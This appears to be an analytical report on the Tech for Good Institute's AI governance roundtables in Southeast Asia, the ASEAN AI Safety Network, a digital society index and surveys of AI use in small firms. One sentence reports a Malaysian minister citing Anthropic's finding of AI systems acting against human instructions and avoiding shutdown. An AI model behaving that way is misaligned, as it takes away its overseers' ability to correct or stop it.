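In these texts, safety is mostly a condition for getting people to use AI. The Tech for Good Institute calls it "the foundation for AI adoption" and links it to flexible, outcome-based rules. In Kuala Lumpur, participants argued that AI can exploit human vulnerability because it communicates in ordinary language, and that its failures can be subtle and emerge slowly. These are real concerns about products already on the market. They also count as safety concerns under Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), which defines AI safety broadly as the management of risks associated with AI.

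The published accounts of the six meetings do not discuss the dangers researchers associate with the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, deception of testers or loss of human control. The closest topic they cover is agentic AI. The Singapore summary mentions the government's framework for it, and participants in Bangkok treated it mainly as a problem of coordination between ministries. OpenAI sent a representative to the Singapore meeting, but the summary records nothing about the risks of the company's models.

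This emphasis has a practical reason, since most companies in the region use AI that others have built, and their regulators deal first with scams, leaks and bad advice. But a country that imports its models still has to decide whether to trust them, and two of the governments have since raised the larger risks. In October, Gobind told parliament that Malaysia recognised the danger of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, as Anthropic had reported. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* presents the AI bill as part of the response. Malaysia is also setting up a national AI safety institute to research and test for such risks.

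Singapore went further on AI policy internationally than it has at home. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety in his speech at the UN General Assembly (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He argued that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The roundtable six months earlier had called for an ASEAN voice in global talks, but its summary contains nothing as ambitious as a convention.

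### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's national leaders created the region's own safety body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, by a declaration dated 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is a forum for cooperation. It brings together expertise, promotes good practice and supports ASEAN's existing groups of digital officials, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025). Its stated aims do not include powers to inspect a model or to order a company to withdraw one.

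The declaration came eleven days before the Institute's brief, which recommended a network of national AI offices. The brief therefore supported a direction governments had already chosen, though its proposals for joint assessments and mutual recognition would require closer ties than an exchange of good practice.

In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports the secretariat's location but gives no opening date. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gives 2026 as the expected launch year. In June, participants in Kuala Lumpur still spoke of Malaysia's work to get the network running. It is unclear whether the secretariat had opened by early December.

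### Who was in the room

The Singapore summary names fifteen people from outside the Institute. Two were government officials, including Wan Sie Lee of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator that developed AI Verify. Four came from technology companies (Amazon, OpenAI, TikTok and Ant International) and two from trade associations. Five were academics or researchers, one came from a law firm, and one came from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Southeast Asia Roundtable* (2026) lists the Mastercard Center as a partner in the event. One would expect a group like this to favour voluntary rules, since the officials had designed them and a binding law would constrain the companies.

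The Kuala Lumpur roundtable had more public officials. Of the ten outside contributors the Tech for Good Institute lists, five worked for government departments or agencies, including the National AI Office, which was preparing the bill. The others came from Microsoft, the American Malaysian Chamber of Commerce, a consultancy and two think tanks. For the Jakarta roundtable, the Institute's *Translating AI Principles into Practice in Indonesia* (2026) lists speakers from two ministries, IBM, a business council and an AI industry body. It also lists Hafiz Noer, who co-wrote the Indonesian chapter of the Institute's 2025 report.

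Few civil society groups were represented. The Manila list includes Democracy.Net.PH, a digital rights group. The Hanoi press release, *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (Tech for Good Institute, 2026), names a media policy institute and an environmental group. None of the six lists includes a trade union, a drivers' association or a consumer group. None includes a Grab employee either. The lists may be incomplete, since several name only "key experts" or the people in a photograph.

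The summaries are good evidence of which subjects came up and what the Institute considered important, but poor evidence that participants agreed. "Participants stressed" could refer to two people or ten, and a reader can't tell whether the official drafting a bill agreed with the company that would have to obey it. The Singapore summary doesn't attribute its conclusions even to participants in general, so its priorities for ASEAN may be the participants' or the Institute's own.

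The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN told to strengthen approaches, frameworks for digital transformation* (2026) gives a second account of the Jakarta meeting, based on a press release from ERIA. It describes a presentation by ERIA's Randeep Kaur on the limits of data protection law for AI, including problems of consent and privacy. The Institute's summary mentions neither Kaur nor the subject, and concentrates on coordination, the skills of government staff and sandboxes. Even the ERIA account quotes only people from the two host organisations.

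Some findings are still specific enough to be useful, no matter who raised them. In Jakarta, participants reported that directorates within a single Indonesian ministry may define the same data differently, and that agencies often share data through one-off arrangements. Participants in Bangkok complained that poor data sharing between agencies limits what sandboxes can achieve. A company would gain little from exaggerating these problems, and officials have some reason to play them down.

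### Evidence of influence

The Tech for Good Institute has access to governments. Officials attended its roundtables, and it lists a separate meeting in Hanoi on 21 May, titled "Mobility, AI and Society", with an institute under Vietnam's Central Commission for Policy and Strategy. Access to officials on that subject could also be valuable to Grab.

It is much harder to show that any government changed a policy because of the Institute. The Asian Development Bank's regional website carries articles by the Institute's staff, including Tan's *Enabling Safe and Inclusive Use of AI in Southeast Asia*, and a piece by Nasruddin (2025) that the Institute published first. Republication extends the Institute's reach, but it doesn't show that any official document cites its research or adopts its advice.

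Malaysia's bill is the best case for comparing the advice with later proposals, because both are public. They match on several points. Eleven days after the roundtable, Gobind called the bill a preventive layer on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The July consultation paper gave a role to industry regulators, and in November Gobind promised to avoid overlapping functions.

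However, he had already announced a risk-based bill with incident reporting in November 2025, seven months before the roundtable. The Institute published its summary on 3 July, only a week before the consultation paper. An official from the National AI Office attended the discussion, and it may have affected details, but Baker McKenzie's account of the paper doesn't mention the Institute. The simplest explanation for the match is that the participants, half of them from public bodies, were describing a policy the government already favoured.

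## The digital society index and the work on AI in small firms

The annual report compares rules. The Institute's other large research project compares how well people and businesses in each country can use digital technology. The Tech for Good Institute's *A Framework for Confident Digital Society* (2025), a working paper from January of that year, defines a "confident digital society" as one that offers equal access, opportunities and trust, so that everyone can take part in the digital economy and benefit from it in a sustainable way. The framework has four parts, each with three components:

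- Quality access covers whether people can get an internet connection, afford it and rely on it.
- Meaningful participation covers online government services, digital literacy and open public data.
- Productive potential covers advanced digital skills, readiness for changes in work, and innovation and competitiveness.
- Digital resilience covers cybersecurity, environmental sustainability and "policy innovation", such as regulatory sandboxes.

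Quality access and meaningful participation make up a country's "foundations", meaning its present state, while productive potential and digital resilience make up its "future-readiness". A country can be high or low on each of these two measures, which gives four categories. A country with good foundations but low future-readiness, for instance, is classed as "displaying confidence".

The paper reviews seven existing indices, most of which cover only some of these topics. The OECD's index of digital government, for example, leaves out individual participation and online safety. The Institute's main contribution is combining indicators, since most of the hundred or so it proposed come from other organisations, including the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and the speed-testing company Ookla. The clearest exception is an indicator for regulatory sandboxes, which uses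 the Institute's own research.

### From framework to scores

In December 2025, the Tech for Good Institute's *Realising a Confident Digital Society* turned the framework into an index. It focuses on the SEA-6 and adds Brunei, Cambodia and Laos for context. The main finding is that the six countries have fairly solid foundations but differ in how ready they are for new technology. The average share of people using the internet in the six rose from 48.9 percent in 2015 to 85.4 percent in 2023, the institute reports, though speed and coverage still lag behind global standards.

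A news story by Justine Irish D. Tabile, which a cryptocurrency site republished as MEXC's *PHL rated ‘ready’ in Digital-Society assessment* (2026), gives the scores, which run from 0 to 100. The Philippine results show how the arithmetic works:

| Part | Component scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Quality access | Access 68.9, affordability 67.9, reliability 51.8 | 62.9 |
| Meaningful participation | Online government 68.9, digital literacy 62.7, open data 79.6 | 70.4 |
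| Productive potential | Digital skills 27.6, future of work 53.6, innovation 36.9 | 39.4 |
| Digital resilience | Cybersecurity 61.7, environment 33.2, policy innovation 71.8 | 55.6 |

The foundations score, 66.6, is the mean of the averages for quality access and meaningful participation, and the future-readiness score, 47.5, is the mean of the other two averages. The country's overall score, 57.1, is the mean of these two scores. The only published figure that doesn't fit this equal weighting is the 66.8 for quality access in the news story. It is probably a misprint, because only 62.9 is consistent with the foundations score.

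Averaging the other countries' component scores in the same way gives the results below, which may differ slightly from the Institute's totals because of rounding.

| Country | Quality access | Meaningful participation | Productive potential | Digital resilience | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 86.6 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 64.7 | 74.1 |
| Malaysia | 74.6 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 60.8 |
| Thailand | 73.1 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
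| Indonesia | 67.9 | 66.1 | 44.7 | 51.4 | 57.5 |
| Philippines | 62.9 | 70.4 | 39.4 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Vietnam | 74.7 | 57.3 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 54.9 |

Singapore is well ahead, and only six points separate the other five. A small change in method could reorder them, so the ranking in the middle of the table means little.

### How ready is "ready"?

The index puts the Philippines in a band called "ready". Countries in this band have adequate access and established ways to participate, but may need to prepare better for risks such as those of emerging technologies. This description is close to the January definition of "displaying confidence", so the Institute seems to have renamed the category. MEXC doesn't give the scores that separate the bands.

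"Adequate" is a generous rating for the Philippines, which has the lowest quality access score of the six countries. It reaches that band because the index takes a simple average, so its open data score, the highest in the region, offsets its slow and unreliable connections. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, in which quality access is a prerequisite for everything else. A household without a usable connection gains nothing from well-organised government datasets.

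The twelve components are weighted equally, so each counts for a twelfth of the total, and open data matters as much as affordability. On meaningful participation, the Philippines ties with Singapore at the top of the six countries, but it would drop to fifth without the open data component. The January proposal also listed the Global Open Data Index as the source for two separate open data indicators. If the final version kept both, it counts the same ranking twice.

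The Philippines ranks third for digital literacy but last of the six countries for digital skills. The rankings differ because literacy covers everyday uses such as office software and online payments, while the skills component measures more advanced abilities, including coding and data science. The low skills score is worrying for a country with a large outsourcing industry.

Some indicators measure whether a policy exists rather than whether it works. The January paper proposed judging online government partly by the availability of a roadmap and a digital identity card. The six countries score between 61.9 and 79.2 on that component. But according to OECD figures in the Tech for Good Institute's *Report Launch* (2026), a summary of the index's public launch in April, people in seven of eight ASEAN countries can access fewer than half of public services through secure, user-friendly digital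 identity platforms.

The choice of indicators also leans towards the business of the Institute's funders. In the January proposal, ten of the thirteen indicators for digital literacy concern digital banking or payments. The Institute explains that many people in the region have no bank account or card, so an e-wallet may be their way into the digital economy. That is a good reason to include payments, but not to make them three-quarters of the measure, since someone who pays bills by phone may still fall for a scam. The proposal also treats the absence of data localisation rules, which keep data inside the country, as a sign of competitiveness. A government would therefore lose points for a policy that the Institute elsewhere calls a legitimate national priority. The Institute described these indicators as preliminary, and the final index may treat them differently.

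### The dashboard, and AI

The Institute later put the index online as an interactive dashboard. It says users can compare the nine countries, look up individual indicators and contribute their own views. The dashboard makes the index easier to use but covers the same nine countries as the report, so Myanmar and Timor-Leste are still missing.

The scores for the three extra countries deserve more caution than those for the other six. Laos scores 50.2 for digital innovation and competitiveness, ahead of Malaysia (48.1), Vietnam (40.8), Indonesia (38.2) and Thailand (38.1), a ranking few investors would expect. One possible cause is missing data, because an average of the few indicators available for a small country can be far too high or too low. The news story lists digital skills scores for all nine countries except Laos.

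Almost nothing in the framework measures AI, and none of its twelve components is about it. The January paper lists "AI literacy and algorithmic literacy" as a possible indicator, but marks it "for discussion" and names no data source. It also proposes four questions on attitudes to technology from a 2023 Ipsos survey about AI, covering optimism about emerging technologies and worries about losing work. The answers show how people felt soon after ChatGPT appeared, but not how many firms use AI, what they use it for or whether anyone checks the results. A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a country is ready for AI.

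### What the surveys say about small firms

The Tech for Good Institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* (2026) points out that no widely used index directly measures small firms' readiness for AI, so governments have no common basis for deciding where to send support. "Skilling" was one of the three themes of the 2026 roundtables, and the Institute pursued it among small firms through a separate series of briefings and focus groups.

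Most of the Tech for Good Institute's survey figures on AI in small firms appear in *Charting the Future* (2026), which summarises a focus group held on 13 April as part of a larger study with LinkedIn. Of workers who use AI, 79 percent taught themselves. Half of the small firms that have not adopted AI name a lack of skills as their main obstacle. More than three-quarters of small firms already use AI-enabled tools on digital platforms, and 73 percent see such tools as a way to compete on more equal terms.

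The summary doesn't name the surveys behind these numbers or give their sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the firms are typical. "AI-enabled platform tools" could also include features that a marketplace switches on for every seller, in which case a shopkeeper whose sales app suggests a price would count as an AI user.

The Institute has given two background figures for small firms' share of employment in the region, 67 percent in April and 85 percent in August. The difference may be because the April summary refers to small and medium-sized firms, while the August one also includes micro firms. It would be safer to check the original source before quoting either figure.

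The regional averages also obscure firms that are so far from using AI that a course on it would do little for them. An August 2026 article on SEADS, the Asian Development Bank's website on development in Southeast Asia, cites a study of Cambodian manufacturers which found that nearly 60 percent of the small and medium-sized ones had no core digital business systems and relied heavily on paper.

### What participants thought and proposed

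The year's work began on 31 January, when Arifah Sharifuddin briefed the ASEAN Business Advisory Council, which represents companies to the region's governments. The argument, set out in the Tech for Good Institute's *Leveraging Inclusive AI Growth Through Innovation* (2026), is that AI tools need varied local data to work well in the region's many languages, and restrictive rules on moving data across borders make that data harder to assemble. Differing national rules also burden small firms most, because they rarely have lawyers.

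The Institute again recommended mutual recognition, this time of data protection rules. It also suggested ready-made compliance kits for small firms and "trusted data corridors", in which firms could test AI systems across borders under shared safeguards. The kits would help almost any small business. Freer data flows would help small exporters and, indirectly, buyers of better AI tools, but regional companies such as Grab would gain first. The summary includes no data on how many small firms have trouble moving data abroad.

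In April, focus group participants raised more everyday obstacles, including AI models trained mostly on English and Western material, poor teaching and worries about what happens to business data. They favoured short, practical courses in local languages, with mentoring from other business owners. They also warned against leaving training to companies with products to sell. That concern is fair here because the study was done with LinkedIn, which sells online courses.

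The August group met online on the 12th, with participants from Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Timor-Leste. They thought most small firms use AI to save time on single tasks such as marketing and design, which brings no lasting advantage. They saw the real return in rebuilding a whole process, and the summary gives the example of a four-day job cut to 30 minutes. Pathania's *How AI Levels the Playing Field for Small Businesses* makes a similar case, but Pathania also took part in the August meeting, so the article is not independent support.

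Participants made three main proposals:

- help owners change how the business runs, instead of teaching staff to use separate tools;
- assess each firm before offering training, and fit the training to its industry;
- set duties for responsible AI by the risk of the use, not the size of the firm.

Vietnam already plans something similar to the second proposal, with assessments, advice and training for at least 500,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2030. The proposal on risk is the most interesting because it goes against the usual calls to spare small businesses from regulation. A five-person clinic that used AI to screen patients would have the same duties as a hospital, while a large retailer that used AI to design posters would have few.

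The August summary makes two claims that sound like research findings but names no source for them. The first is that low trust is the "strongest predictor" of whether a firm stays at the stage before adoption. The second is that projects with outside partners are about twice as likely to lead to adoption as those a firm runs alone. Even if the second claim is right, firms that can find and pay a partner may have been more likely to succeed anyway. The proposals are sensible and come from people who know the field, but they aren't evidence that any particular programme works.

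### The summit in Jakarta

The August meeting fed into the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit, a closed gathering that the Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) coordinates with the ASEAN Secretariat's support. SIIA (2026) had announced that the focus group's recommendations would be discussed further at the summit. Its account of the meeting mentions gaps in digital infrastructure and the need for finance, as well as skills and trust. The Tech for Good Institute leads the summit's work on digital transformation. On 14 September it presented its findings in Jakarta and led a panel on how small firms can adopt AI responsibly. AI adoption was one of six subjects on the agenda, which also included energy and security, according to SIIA's *[Closed Door] 3rd ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS)*.

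SIIA planned to send the recommendations in a policy memorandum to the ASEAN Secretariat and member states' permanent representatives before the leaders' summit in November. A second route to governments is the business council's mentoring programme for small firms, which began in 2017. In *Building AI-Ready MSMEs Through Public-Private Collaboration*, Romero describes a new version of the programme with a strong focus on AI and promises to turn the focus group's findings into policy recommendations.

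Governments were already interested in spreading AI among small firms. Teo's plans for Singapore's turn as ASEAN chair, for example, build on the Philippines' efforts to do so, according to The Star's *Singapore to lead Asean AI push* (2026). Later support for small firms would therefore be weak evidence of the Institute's influence. It would be stronger evidence if a government adopted one of the less obvious proposals, such as duties based on the risk of each use of AI.

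### Ming Tan's case for nonprofits

Ming Tan, the Institute's founding director, argues in *Why Southeast Asia's AI Future Depends on the Nonprofit Sector* that help for companies is not enough. Tan writes that charities and social enterprises have the trust of communities that companies and governments struggle to reach, and that those communities fall further behind if AI spreads only among businesses and a few well-funded charities. The Asian Development Bank republished the piece in July 2026.

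Tan illustrates this with an imagined farmer after a typhoon. In one version, commodity traders use AI to predict the crop failure and profit from it, while an underfunded charity takes three weeks to assess the damage. In the other, satellite images trigger an automatic insurance payment to the farmer's phone. Tan also gives a real example from West Sumatra, where the Indonesian group KKI Warsi uses solar-powered listening devices to detect chainsaws and alert village forest guards. The technology depends on people who know the forest and can respond. Tan gives no figures on whether illegal logging fell.

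According to Tan, nonprofits need clear uses for AI, orderly data, rules for handling it safely, skilled people and longer-term funding before they can use AI well. The evidence on funding comes from the United States, where a 2025 study found that nearly 90 percent of grantmakers offered no help with implementing AI. Tan concedes that no similar figures exist for Southeast Asia but assumes the pattern is comparable.

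The argument is plausible, particularly about trust, but its origins matter. Tan drew on a public conversation with a director of Google's philanthropic arm at an event hosted by that arm, and the article recommends that companies like Google lend nonprofits their expertise. It also presents a data organisation co-founded by the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth as a model for funders. The Asian Development Bank's version discloses Grab's seed funding but not the Mastercard Center's support.
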